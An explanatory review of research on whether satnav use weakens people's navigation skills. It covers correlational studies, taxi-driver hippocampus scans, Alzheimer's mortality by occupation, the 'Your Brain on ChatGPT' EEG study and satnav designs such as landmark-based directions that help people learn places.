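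Yavuz and colleagues measured reliance on satnavs with Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire, leaving out one question that they thought did not measure reliance. People who relied on satnavs more did not travel further in the navigation game. The estimated effect was -0.02, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.03, where a positive number would mean that they took longer routes. The sample gave the researchers a 98% chance of detecting a small effect. People who played more video games did navigate better, so the navigation game could detect differences associated with a daily habit. Satnav reliance may have mattered more for women, but the article gives two different results for this (p = .08 and p = .03), and the effect was tiny either way.

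This may differ from the Montreal results because the two tests require different skills. Sea Hero Quest players get a map at the start and have to remember it. Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers had to learn the maze's layout by moving through it, and the heavy users' most consistent weakness was in noticing landmarks. The four levels that Yavuz and colleagues chose had very few landmarks. Years with a satnav might make people less observant without making them worse at planning a route from a map. But this explanation came after the results, and the simpler one is that the drivers' correlations of about -.2 were partly luck.

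A smaller study also found little harm. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* tested 108 Chinese students, who saw a building marked on a street view and had to find it on a rotated map. Students who felt dependent on satnav apps found it as quickly and as accurately as the others. They seemed to look at more points on the screen first, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

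Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, tested 895 British drivers with an average age of 71, about four in five of whom used a satnav. The more often drivers used one, the lower they rated their own orientation, but frequent users did no worse than the others on tests of orientation and memory. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that confidence affects who uses a satnav more than ability does. Among drivers who did poorly on one of the orientation tests, satnav users drove more than non-users, about 6,400 miles a year compared with about 5,000.

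These older drivers had been driving for about 49 years on average, and had learned to find their way long before satnavs were common. If years of satnav use wear away a skill that people already have, we would expect to see it in drivers like these. The lack of any difference is therefore evidence against skill decay, but only mild evidence, because satnav use was low and the researchers tested everyone only once. Only about one in eight of the satnav users turned it on for most or all journeys.

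For people who have grown up with satnavs, the worry is that they may never learn to navigate well without them. He, Protzko and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and concluded that relying on satnavs may hold back younger adults' navigation and make them more anxious about it. But the survey relied on people's own reports. Younger adults have also had fewer years of finding their way, so a 20-year-old might feel less sure of herself than a 60-year-old even if satnavs had never existed.

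### How both explanations could be true

Most researchers in this field accept that causation could run both ways. Topete and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who lack confidence in their navigation use satnavs more, get less practice, and so have even less reason to be confident.

Suppose Ana and Ben move to the same town on the same day, and Ben is slightly worse at finding his way. He gets lost twice in the first week and starts using a satnav for every journey. Ana gets lost once, works out where she went wrong, and carries on without one. A year later, the gap in their navigation ability has grown. A psychologist who tests them only then will find that Ben, the heavy satnav user, is the worse navigator, but won't be able to tell how much of the gap existed when they arrived.

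If the cycle is real, the correlations in these studies would exaggerate the harm that satnavs do, because they would also include differences in navigation ability that existed before people used them. But other differences between users and non-users could hide the harm. Morrissey and colleagues' satnav users drove more miles and travelled more widely than non-users, which gave them more chances to learn about places. A correlation near zero, like the one from Sea Hero Quest, could in principle come from a real harm and an equal advantage cancelling out, though that would be quite a coincidence.

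The cycle also depends on people using their satnavs routinely, and there Topete and colleagues' results are more encouraging. People reported using turn-by-turn directions most in places they had never visited, less in places they had visited a few times, and least in places they knew well. This was true even of people with a poor sense of direction. The most common use was to get estimates of time and traffic, which even someone with a perfect cognitive map would find useful. So the typical young driver in this study seems to have used the satnav to supplement what she knew rather than replace it.

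People use satnav most in unfamiliar places, which is where they have to build a new cognitive map. Someone who turns it off only after she has learned the way to work gets plenty of practice at following a known route but little at working out a new one, which is the ability Dahmani and Bohbot set out to measure.

How people use the satnav in those places may matter as well. In a separate questionnaire study, *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used a satnav to orient themselves felt more dependent on it but scored higher on a map task. A questionnaire that counts only hours of use would group them with people who never look at the map. This might be one reason the results on long-term use are so mixed.

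### The trial that would decide

Randomly assigning who uses a satnav would break the cycle. Making people start would be awkward now that so many already have one, but researchers could recruit regular users and randomly assign half of them to give up turn-by-turn directions for a year. This group could still use traffic estimates, which leave the choice of turns to the driver. The other half would carry on as usual. Random assignment would spread weak navigators, anxious people and any unmeasured traits about evenly between the groups.

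Everyone would take the same tests at the start and end, without aid, in places they had never seen. The tests should include finding a detour, pointing to unseen landmarks and navigating both a real neighbourhood and a virtual one. The scorers should not know which group each person was in. The researchers would also need records of satnav use from people's phones, as both Topete and Yavuz and their colleagues recommend, because people don't reliably remember how much they use a device and some of those asked to give up directions would surely cheat.

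If the group without directions navigated better, that would be the first solid evidence that everyday satnav use holds back people's ability to find their way. If the groups did equally well, that would suggest that the correlations in the earlier studies mostly reflect who chooses to use a satnav. Testing everyone again six months after the trial would show whether any difference lasted.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. A correlation of -.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 of a standard deviation between two equal groups. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If half of the correlation came from poor navigators choosing satnavs, researchers would need about 400 in each.

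Ideally, researchers would run the trial twice, once with people who learned to navigate before they had a satnav and once with teenagers who were learning to drive. A gap among the older group would suggest that their skills had decayed, while a gap among the teenagers would suggest that they had failed to learn. Topete and colleagues suspect that satnavs may do more harm to people who start using them at or before the age when they learn to drive.

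The closest existing study, *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018), is much smaller. It tested 33 healthy people at the start and end of the three-month smart-glasses experiment, in which 17 of them used the glasses. Miola and colleagues, who rated the experiment as having a high risk of bias, report that the two groups did equally well at estimating directions and at finding efficient routes without a marked path. Only one other study of the 23 in their review, Dahmani and Bohbot's, tested people again later.

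Three months is short compared with the years of use that people worry about. With groups of 17 and 16, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is more than twice what we would expect from the Montreal drivers' correlations.

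## What happens in the hippocampus when a device chooses the route?

When people work out their own route, activity in part of the hippocampus follows the layout of the streets around them, but it doesn't seem to when they follow instructions. This is the main finding of a 2017 brain-scanning experiment in which two dozen people each watched about 45 minutes of film. Some writers on satnavs and AI make the much stronger claim that relying on a satnav shrinks the hippocampus, but they appear to infer this from other research, mainly on London taxi drivers, and not from scans of satnav users. Such shrinkage would be serious, because the region also supports memory for events and is one of the first to shrink in Alzheimer's disease.

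### Choosing turns in Soho

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, taught the layout of Soho, a dense district of central London, to 24 adults who barely knew the area. The participants had a week to study its streets and 23 destinations, then took a two-hour walking tour that included tests. The next day they watched ten films, shot at walking pace, of routes they had not walked. They watched in a functional MRI scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen as a sign that a brain region is working harder.

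In five of the films, participants saw a destination, judged whether it lay to the left or right, and chose the best direction at each junction. They chose correctly about 80% of the time. In the other five, the researchers asked them not to navigate and told them which button to press. All the films followed a fixed route, whatever participants chose.

The researchers wanted to know whether the hippocampus responds to how well connected a street is. They used degree centrality, which is the number of other stretches of street that join the one a person is on. Suppose Ana is walking along a stretch that meets three others at a crossroads ahead and two others at the junction behind. Its degree centrality is five. If she turns at the crossroads into a dead end, the number falls to three. If she turns into a street that leads to another crossroads, it rises to six.

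Each time the film entered a new street, activity in the right posterior hippocampus (the back part, on the right side) tended to rise if the new street had more connections than the last one and fall if it had fewer. This effect was significant only in the films where people were navigating (t = 4.24, against 1.17 for the others). A t value expresses how far an average is from zero relative to the uncertainty about it, and with 24 people it has to reach about 2.07 to be significant. The difference between the two kinds of film was also significant (t = 4.64), so the contrast doesn't depend on one result just passing the threshold and the other just missing it.

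The participants were probably remembering the connections rather than seeing them in the films. When Javadi and colleagues showed the films to 11 people who didn't know Soho, the viewers could not reliably tell whether the number of connections had gone up or down. Two people trained on the area could. When the film took a wrong turn and forced a detour, activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, rose with the number of options beyond the next junction. This too happened only when people were navigating.

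Participants in the experiment were told which button to press instead of using a satnav. This is a reasonable imitation of turn-by-turn directions, but a driver with a satnav can still keep track of where she is, and these participants were told not to. The researchers also gave them a different question to think about at the start, whether they could buy a drink at the place on the screen, so the films differed in more than who chose the turns.

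Javadi and colleagues tested people on streets they had just studied thoroughly, so the hippocampus had a layout to recall. But people use satnavs most in places they don't know, where they have little to recall and may not form a cognitive map at all. The Soho result fits the idea that people following instructions don't use their knowledge of the streets, but it doesn't show how they acquire that knowledge or fail to.

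A scan taken during a task shows how hard a brain region is working at that moment, not whether it has been damaged. Leg muscles work less on an escalator than on the stairs, but showing that escalators waste muscle would require measuring people's legs before and after a year of using them. The participants who showed no clear response in one film responded in the next, when they had to navigate again, so their hippocampus was evidently still able to respond.

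### What learning 25,000 streets does to the brain

The evidence for lasting change comes from a different kind of scan, structural MRI, which measures the volume of grey matter in each region. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues at University College London compared London taxi drivers with people who did not drive taxis. In the drivers, the posterior (back) part of the hippocampus was larger and the anterior (front) part was smaller. Both differences were greater in those who had driven taxis for longer, according to *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a review of brain scans of people in different jobs.

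The taxi drivers might have differed from other people for reasons unrelated to navigation, such as sitting in traffic all day. Maguire, Woollett and Spiers therefore compared them in 2006 with London bus drivers, who spend as long at the wheel but follow regular routes. Clark, Monk and colleagues (2020) report in *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* that the taxi drivers again had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front.

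Bus drivers are the closest group in this research to lifelong satnav users, since someone else decides where they turn, but they differ in knowing their routes by heart. The comparison with taxi drivers also can't show that bus drivers had lost anything, because the taxi drivers' posterior hippocampus may have grown while the bus drivers' stayed the same.

To find out whether the hippocampus grows when people learn a city, researchers had to scan them beforehand. London taxi drivers have to memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station. Learning "the Knowledge", as this is known, usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 male trainees at the start of their training, along with 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned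 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 men in the comparison group.

At the start, the three groups had similar brain scans and similar results on memory and IQ tests. By the end, grey matter had increased in the posterior hippocampus on both sides in the men who qualified. Woollett and Maguire found no change anywhere in the brain in the other two groups. Because they scanned the same people twice, their results are much better evidence than the earlier comparisons that the learning caused the growth.

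The study was not a randomised experiment, because the trainees decided how much they trained. Those who qualified spent about 35 hours a week on training, and those who failed about 17. Woollett and Maguire suggest that the men who qualified may also have had a genetic tendency towards this kind of brain change. The group who failed was half the size, so a smaller change in their scans would have been harder to detect. They had evidently learned something about the city without any growth that the scans picked up, since they were as good as the qualified drivers at judging which London landmarks were closest to each other.

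The growth also seems to have weakened some other kinds of memory. After qualifying, the drivers were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour than the men who had not trained. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, taxi drivers recalled fewer word pairs than other people.

The taxi drivers most relevant to satnavs are those who have retired. Woollett and Maguire mention earlier work in which retired drivers showed the opposite pattern to working ones, in both brain scans and memory tests. They take this as a hint that the changes reverse when drivers no longer need the Knowledge, but the evidence does not come from scanning the same men before and after retirement. Even if they are right, it would mean that an exceptional enlargement fades, and most satnav users never had one.

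### Does the size of the hippocampus matter to ordinary navigators?

Taxi drivers are an extreme case, and the link between the hippocampus and navigation is hard to find in the general population. Clark and colleagues scanned 217 people aged 20 to 41, excluding anyone with unusual expertise, such as taxi drivers, pilots and keen orienteers. Their navigation tests included judging distances between landmarks, remembering a route and drawing a sketch map. Scores varied widely, so the researchers had a good chance of seeing any strong relationship with brain volume.

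The researchers found no relationship between grey matter in the hippocampus and the overall navigation score, whether they looked at the whole hippocampus, its front and back parts separately, or the ratio between the two. They also found no difference between roughly the best tenth of navigators and the worst tenth. Better scores on one part of the test, route knowledge, went with more grey matter in a tiny patch at the edge of the hippocampus, but the patch was part of a larger area centred on neighbouring regions. An earlier study of 90 people had also found no relationship.

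Smaller studies have sometimes found a link between hippocampal size and navigation. In *Cognitive mapping style relates to posterior–anterior hippocampal volume ratio*, young adults who said they relied more on mental maps had a larger posterior hippocampus relative to the anterior part. In *An intrinsic association between olfactory identification and spatial memory in humans*, the 23 people who navigated by a spatial strategy tended to make fewer errors if their right hippocampus was larger (r = -.51). Among the 32 who used a response strategy, the correlation was almost zero (r = -.03). Perhaps size matters only for people whose strategy depends on the hippocampus, but 23 is a small group, and the correlation for all 55 people was not significant. Clark and colleagues note that most studies in this field have had only 20 to 30 participants, and that researchers have rarely tried to repeat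 results from subgroups.

If hippocampal size makes little difference to navigation within the normal range, slightly smaller hippocampi in satnav users would reveal little about how well they find their way.

### Taxi drivers and Alzheimer's disease

Some people fear that satnav use might make dementia more likely, and a study of death certificates has drawn more attention to the idea. *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (Patel, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 443 occupations using almost nine million deaths in the United States from 2020 to 2022. Taxi and ambulance drivers had the lowest share of deaths from Alzheimer's disease.

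| Occupation | Average age at death | Alzheimer's deaths out of all deaths | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance drivers | 64 | 10 of 1,348 | 0.91% |
| Taxi drivers | 68 | 171 of 16,658 | 1.03% |
| Bus drivers | 74 | 1,345 of 43,295 | 1.65% |
| Ship captains | 73 | 117 of 4,199 | 2.12% |
| Aircraft pilots | 78 | 387 of 8,465 | 2.34% |
| Everyone in the study | 74 | 348,328 of 8,972,221 | 1.69% |

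Age at death matters because Alzheimer's disease mostly kills old people, and taxi and ambulance drivers died relatively young. Patel and colleagues adjusted for age at death, sex, ethnicity and education, which narrowed the gap, but the share of taxi drivers' deaths caused by Alzheimer's was still about 60% of the average. The figure for ambulance drivers is based on only ten Alzheimer's deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 0.35% to 1.48%.

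Patel and colleagues suggest that constant route-finding might protect the hippocampus, whereas bus drivers, pilots and captains mostly follow routes set in advance. To check this, they looked at other forms of dementia, which are less centred on the hippocampus, and found that taxi and ambulance drivers did not stand out. This result counts against some rival explanations, such as doctors being slow to diagnose any kind of dementia in drivers.

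Patel and colleagues call selection perhaps the most important limitation of their study. People with a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease may be less likely to become taxi drivers or to stay in the job. The researchers reply that symptoms usually appear after working age, too late to affect someone's career. But a lifelong trait could affect their choice of job much earlier. One scientist, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, thought it just as likely that people with good spatial skills flourish in these jobs and can withstand more brain damage before symptoms appear. The scientist also thought it premature to advise drivers to turn off their satnavs to prevent dementia.

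The death certificates do not record satnav use. A taxi driver who died in 2021 aged 68 probably spent most of his career without one. If handing over the choice of route raised the risk of Alzheimer's disease, bus drivers might have a higher share of deaths from it, but their adjusted share was about average. Patel and colleagues present their findings as a source of hypotheses and say that the design does not allow conclusions about cause.

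### Where the claim about shrinking comes from

An early version of the claim appears in McGill University's *GPS puts our brains on autopilot* (2016), a short news item whose headline adds that this "could be shrinking our grey matter". The item is a quotation from Véronique Bohbot, the neuroscientist who later wrote the study of 50 drivers with her colleague Louisa Dahmani. Bohbot conjectured that with GPS the hippocampus "may be lacking this requirement to work for decades", and the item mentions no scan.

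*The GPS for Thinking* (2026), a review arguing that AI could weaken students' ability to plan and check their own thinking, presents the conjecture as an established result. It says neuroimaging has confirmed that frequent satnav users have less grey matter in the hippocampus, and cites a 2017 paper by Dahmani and Bohbot. Their study of satnav habits came out in 2020, and it tested behaviour in virtual mazes without any brain scans. The review also misdescribes Ishikawa's 2008 experiment, saying that the phone users reached their destinations efficiently, when they had walked further and stopped more often than the people with paper maps.

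Neither account can be traced to an identifiable scan showing that satnav users have smaller hippocampi. In their three-month smart-glasses experiment, Fajnerová and colleagues studied the functional connectivity of the hippocampus, which is how closely its activity rises and falls with that of other regions, rather than whether it had shrunk.

*The GPS for Thinking* sums up the taxi-driver research as "what you use, you build; what you outsource, you lose". Woollett and Maguire's scans support the first half, at least for people who practise 35 hours a week for several years. The second half doesn't follow from the first. Marathon training builds muscle, but that doesn't mean people who don't train are losing it. Satnav users also still use the hippocampus for other things, including remembering what happened yesterday.

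The claim could still be true. Researchers could test it by adding brain scans to a year-long trial of giving up turn-by-turn directions. But the trainees who failed the Knowledge showed no detectable change after three years, so a year of ordinary driving without a satnav might well be too little to produce any detectable change.

### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

Readers can easily confuse activity with lasting change in the same way when they interpret the best-known brain study of AI use. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, to record brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools, and everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. The researchers measured connectivity,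 or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related.

Connectivity was strongest in the people without tools, weaker in the search-engine users and weakest in the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. Neither result is surprising, because people who hand over much of the writing have less of it to do, and it is hard for them to quote sentences they didn't compose. Like the Soho experiment, these results show what happened while people were getting help with a task.

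Kosmyna and colleagues also ran a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Only this session could show an effect that lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. They use the term "cognitive debt" for the drawbacks they think build up with AI use.

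Only 18 people took part, divided between the two conditions. They wrote on topics they had already written about, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in their comment on the ChatGPT study that no group returned to a familiar topic with its usual tool. So the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching tools from that of repeating a topic. By then, the unaided group had also practised writing without help three times in the experiment, while the ChatGPT users had not. Having less practice at a particular exercise would be a fairly minor failure to learn, and would not show that ChatGPT had weakened an ability people already had.

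Stanković and colleagues also calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual 80% chance would require about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. They object that the study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for their number, and that the researchers contradict themselves about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

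The EEG results are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure a group's total brain activity. By that count, ChatGPT users had more of these stronger connections in the beta range than unaided writers did. Search-engine users could quote from their essays about as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more help always means more cognitive debt. Stanković and colleagues think the study shows differences in attention during the task, but they see no strong evidence of an effect on the ability to learn.

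The finding has nonetheless begun to appear without its caveats. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, gives the ChatGPT study's sample as 54 people and mentions "lingering effects" when they later wrote unaided. Only the 18 people in the fourth session could have shown such effects.

On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna's team describes the study as preliminary and explains that EEG can't precisely locate activity in deep parts of the brain such as the hippocampus. The team's stated next step is functional MRI, the method Javadi and colleagues used, which could show whether the hippocampus is less active while people write with ChatGPT. To show a lasting change, the researchers would have to scan far more than 18 people, and scan them again after they stopped using ChatGPT.

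## Which satnav designs helped people learn the place?

Two changes to ordinary satnavs have clearly helped people learn a place in experiments. One is to name landmarks in the spoken directions. The other is to replace the directions with a sound that seems to come from the destination, so that walkers choose their own turns. Drivers who heard landmarks named made about half as many mistakes, or fewer, when they repeated the route alone. Newcomers who followed the sound were about twice as accurate at pointing to the places they had visited. However, most of the tests took place in the same area and within an hour of the journey. No experiment has yet shown that a redesigned satnav preserves people's general ability to find their way, as opposed to helping them learn one place.

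### Directions that name a landmark

Spoken satnav directions ordinarily give distances and junctions. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, tested the effect of mentioning buildings as well. In a simulator built like the inside of a Volkswagen, 46 people drove for about eight minutes through a virtual city on a route with seven turns. Everyone saw an arrow projected onto the road at each turn, but the spoken directions differed.

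Seventeen drivers heard standard directions, such as "Please turn right at the next intersection." Sixteen heard the name of a building and a sentence about what it was for, as in "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." The other 13 heard a version based on a questionnaire they had filled in, which described a cinema, for example, as the place to watch their favourite film.

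The drivers then repeated the route without directions. Whenever someone strayed more than 15 metres from it, the researchers stopped the car and put it back at the last correct point. Finally, everyone drew a map of the city.

| Average per driver | Standard directions | Landmark named | Landmark named with a personal detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the unaided drive | 4.94 | 2.25 | 1.54 |
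| Landmarks on the sketch map | 3.71 | 5.88 | 6.31 |
| Landmarks matched with the correct turn | 1.88 | 4.25 | 5.23 |

Naming landmarks reduced errors by more than a standard deviation, a very large effect for this field. The personal details may have helped a little more, but the groups were too small to tell. Drivers who heard the landmarks kept to their lane and the speed limit as well as the others did. The difference in the three groups' ratings of mental demand narrowly missed significance (p = .056), so following the landmark directions may have taken slightly more effort.

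Before the unaided drive, Gramann and colleagues also showed the drivers pictures of buildings. Those who had heard standard directions were worst at recognising the buildings where they had turned, and better with buildings they had simply driven past, although travellers most need to remember the turns. The researchers suspect that the phrase "next intersection" drew attention to the junction and away from its surroundings. If so, the standard wording suppresses learning, and naming a building partly reverses that effect. Their explanation fits the attention account that Gardony and Taylor prefer.

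One person scored the sketch maps and knew which directions each driver had heard, so the map results are less trustworthy than the driving errors, which came from the car's recorded position. The maps were also too poor for the researchers to judge how well drivers had learned the city's layout. The experiment shows that drivers learned landmarks and turns, but not whether naming the building was enough or the extra sentence also helped.

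Anna Wunderlich and Klaus Gramann later tested the method outside the simulator as well. *Overcoming Spatial Deskilling Using Landmark-Based Navigation Assistance Systems* describes experiments in which people drove in the simulator without the projected arrows, watched a video of a guided journey along a real city route, or walked through real streets. Across five experiments, people who heard landmark directions consistently learned landmarks and routes better than people who heard standard directions, whatever their spatial ability.

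One of the simulator experiments also tested whether the learning lasted. About three weeks after a single guided drive, 42 people came back without knowing that they would face questions about the same city. They looked at pictures of junctions and indicated whether they had turned there, driven straight on or never seen the place, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. At junctions where people had turned, the researchers counted a turn in either direction as correct. People who had heard standard directions were right 52% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had heard landmarks named and 61% for those who had heard personal details, so a modest benefit lasted.

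### A distant landmark that never disappears

Naming a building helps a traveller remember a turn but gives little sense of where that turn lies in the town. Liu, Singh and Lin (2022), in *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning*, tried to supply that information. They had 55 students in virtual-reality headsets walk through an imitation of Sydney's botanical gardens, following spoken turn-by-turn directions. The Sydney Opera House, the Sydney Tower and a lighthouse stood in the distance, but trees and other objects hid them about 60% of the time. For 28 of the students, the headset drew the outline of one of these landmarks whenever something blocked the view, giving them a constant guide to direction.

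Afterwards, the students unexpectedly had to draw a map of the gardens. Those who had seen the outlines scored 3.24 on a scale from -2 to 5, and the others scored 3.05. Of the score's seven measures, only the two for angles differed significantly between the groups. The maps of the students with the outlines were rotated by about 10 degrees on average, and the others' by about 17 degrees. Students with the outlines did not remember significantly more landmarks or judge distances significantly better. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if they had learned with a compass.

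Students who saw the outlines took 268 seconds to walk the route, while the others took 213. Liu and colleagues think the extra time shows that people were looking around more, though they accept that some may have hesitated. Students who saw the outlines may have learned more simply because they spent longer in the park. The researchers adjusted the map scores for time, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

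In a second experiment, reported in *Redesigning navigational aids using virtual global landmarks to improve spatial knowledge retrieval* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), 27 students explored the same gardens without outlines. They then pointed and walked to landmarks they had passed, sometimes with the outlines on and sometimes with them off. With the outlines, their pointing errors were about 24% smaller and they walked about 30% less far. These results measure aided performance, because the students had the outlines only during the test and not while they were learning, so the apparently much larger benefits aren't directly comparable with those in the first experiment. The 27 students' reported average age and spatial test scores match those of the first study's comparison group, so the two groups were probably the same people.

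The second experiment also suggests a possible drawback, since students looked at nearby landmarks far less often when the outlines were visible. If newcomers to a place did the same, the outlines might improve their sense of direction but leave them with fewer details to remember the place by. In the first experiment, though, both groups remembered about the same number of landmarks. Ilchenko, Kapaj and colleagues report in *Virtual landmark cues improve spatial learning* that virtual landmarks also helped people learn their way around indoors.

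### How much information is enough?

In *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing more landmarks helps. In the study, 49 adults travelled through three virtual cities using a phone-style map, which appeared 17 times on each journey for five seconds at a time. The map showed three, five or seven buildings along the route, and each person saw all three versions, each in a different city.

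People recognised more landmarks and remembered more turns when the map showed five buildings than when it showed three, but seven gave no further improvement. With seven buildings, a brain signal that tends to grow with mental effort was about 15% stronger. Cheng and colleagues conclude that five buildings gave the best balance. That number probably won't apply to other routes. The evidence on effort is fairly weak, because the differences in brain signal only just reached significance (p = .046 and p = .040) and the strength of a person's signal did not predict how much they learned. The researchers had asked everyone to learn the landmarks, which few satnav users set out to do.

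An, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation*, used recordings from the same experiment to train software to tell from a person's brain signals how many buildings the map was showing. It could tell three from seven with up to 91% accuracy. The researchers suggest that a satnav could simplify its map when it detects that the user is overloaded, but they have not tested such a device. Each person saw the three-building and seven-building maps in different cities and at different times, and the researchers trained and tested the software on each person separately. It may therefore have learned to recognise a particular journey, or drift in the recordings over the session, instead of mental effort.

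Another design gives the same directions by voice and on a screen at once. In an experiment by Seminati and colleagues, in which people drove to a hidden landmark, this made them more accurate and more consistent than a screen alone. The median variation in each person's error across the five routes was 59 metres with both, 69 metres with the screen alone and 75 metres with the voice alone. The researchers had expected this because people usually judge more precisely when two senses give them the same information.

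However, the variation was 58 metres when people had no satnav and sat in a car that drove itself. According to the article's abstract, people were more accurate with the combined satnav than with none, but the results show no significant difference. The combined satnav therefore undid some of the harm done by a screen alone, but it didn't teach people more than they would have learned as passengers. Passengers are also an easy group to match, and Seminati and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with people who drive themselves without a satnav.

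### Letting the walker choose the turns

All of these aids still indicate where to turn. Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, tested a phone app called Soundscape that indicates only where the destination is. It plays a steady clip-clop that seems to come from the direction of the destination, however the user turns. When the user faces within about 22 degrees of that direction, a high "ting" joins in. The user has to work out which paths lead that way.

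The researchers sent 53 people on a scavenger hunt for five places on Microsoft's campus, including a volleyball court and a hidden door. Twenty-four were interns who had been there less than three weeks, and 29 were staff who had worked there at least six months, some more than 20 years. About half of each group followed the sound. The others followed turn-by-turn directions, which an experimenter read out because navigation apps could not place the turns accurately on the campus footpaths. Nobody could see their own position on a map.

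Before the hunt, everyone stood at the starting point and tried to point to the five places. All four groups were off by about 50 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guessing. After the hunt, they pointed again from the same spot and from a new one, then marked the places on a map without labels. The table shows their average errors.

| Average error | Newcomers, spoken turns | Newcomers, sound | Staff, spoken turns | Staff, sound |
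|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Marking places on the map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

Newcomers who followed the sound did much better than those who followed spoken turns. All four groups walked about the same distance, averaging about 2.3 kilometres. Among staff, the kind of aid made little difference.

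Beforehand, the staff were no better than the newcomers at pointing to the five places, but they learned the places well even with spoken turn-by-turn directions. They probably already had a cognitive map of the campus and could fit the new places into it. If so, the choice of satnav matters most to someone like Ana in her first weeks in a new town.

Clemenson and colleagues think the sound helped because it made people take an active part in finding the way, and people who followed it did take more varied routes. But the sound also told them where the volleyball court was throughout the walk towards it, which is much of what they needed to know for the pointing test. The other group didn't have this information. To separate the two explanations, researchers could play the sound to people who also receive spoken turns. If this group learned as much as people who had only the sound, the information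 would explain the benefit rather than the choice of turns.

The experiment was also small. The researchers calculated that they needed 80 people to detect a medium-sized effect, but they tested 53. When they compared how much each person had improved since the first pointing test, the newcomers' advantage was not quite significant. The researchers worked for Microsoft and were testing a Microsoft app on the company's staff and interns. The result could still be right, but somebody else needs to repeat the experiment. For safety, the researchers chose an area without roads, and they accept that turn-by-turn directions may still work better in a car. A driver who follows a sound through a town with a river and a one-way system could easily end up at a closed bridge.

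A map is the simplest aid that leaves the choice to the traveller, and it doesn't improve every kind of knowledge either. In a 2023 experiment in *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge*, people explored a virtual environment with a map, with verbal instructions or with no aid. Those with a map were better at rebuilding the layout afterwards, but they were no more accurate at pointing from one place to another. We may therefore learn little about other kinds of knowledge from a good result on a single test. That makes it more reassuring that Clemenson's newcomers did better both at pointing and on the map.

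### Making people work for directions

In 2007, Avi Parush and colleagues explored two ways of making a satnav deliberately less helpful to keep travellers involved. The system either gave help only when travellers asked for it or quizzed them along the way about where they were.

Quizzes may work because they give travellers a reason to pay attention. Expecting a test protected people's memory in Grinschgl's picture-copying experiments, and it may also be why Kim and Bock's walkers learned while an experimenter told them where to turn. But travellers may stop paying attention once the quizzes stop, and many would switch the quizzes off.

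Help on request depends even more on the user. In Hejtmánek's experiment, less confident navigators looked at the map more. If they also asked for help more, this design would give the least practice to the people who needed it most.

Gramann and colleagues describe another approach, in which systems give less and less detailed directions as the user gets to know an area, so that she has to remember more of the way herself. A related design, by Burnett and Lee, shows routes the driver has taken before, so that she can connect today's journey to earlier ones. Both designs work only in places the user already partly knows, so neither helps people learn a place on their first visit, when they rely on directions most.

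Many people already do something similar for themselves, as the young Californians in Topete's study reported. A satnav that faded out its directions automatically would therefore matter mainly to people like Ben, who leave them on out of habit.

Designs that make drivers work harder can also be dangerous because, as Gramann and colleagues warn, they leave less attention for controlling the car. In their simulator, average ratings of mental demand rose from 40 to 67 when drivers had to remember the route themselves. Their steering got no worse, but distraction is more dangerous in real traffic. Quizzes are probably better suited to pedestrians, who can stop to answer them. Safety is therefore a practical reason to name landmarks, which improved learning without asking drivers to do anything extra.

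### Have ordinary satnavs adopted any of this?

Navigation apps were slow to adopt these designs. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues wrote that apps still typically gave distances, such as "turn left in 200 m", and did not refer to landmarks. Google Maps has since begun to name landmarks in some of its spoken directions. Of the design changes, naming landmarks has the best evidence, but the experiments tested particular wordings at every turn of a short route, so an app that names a petrol station now and then may not have the same effect.

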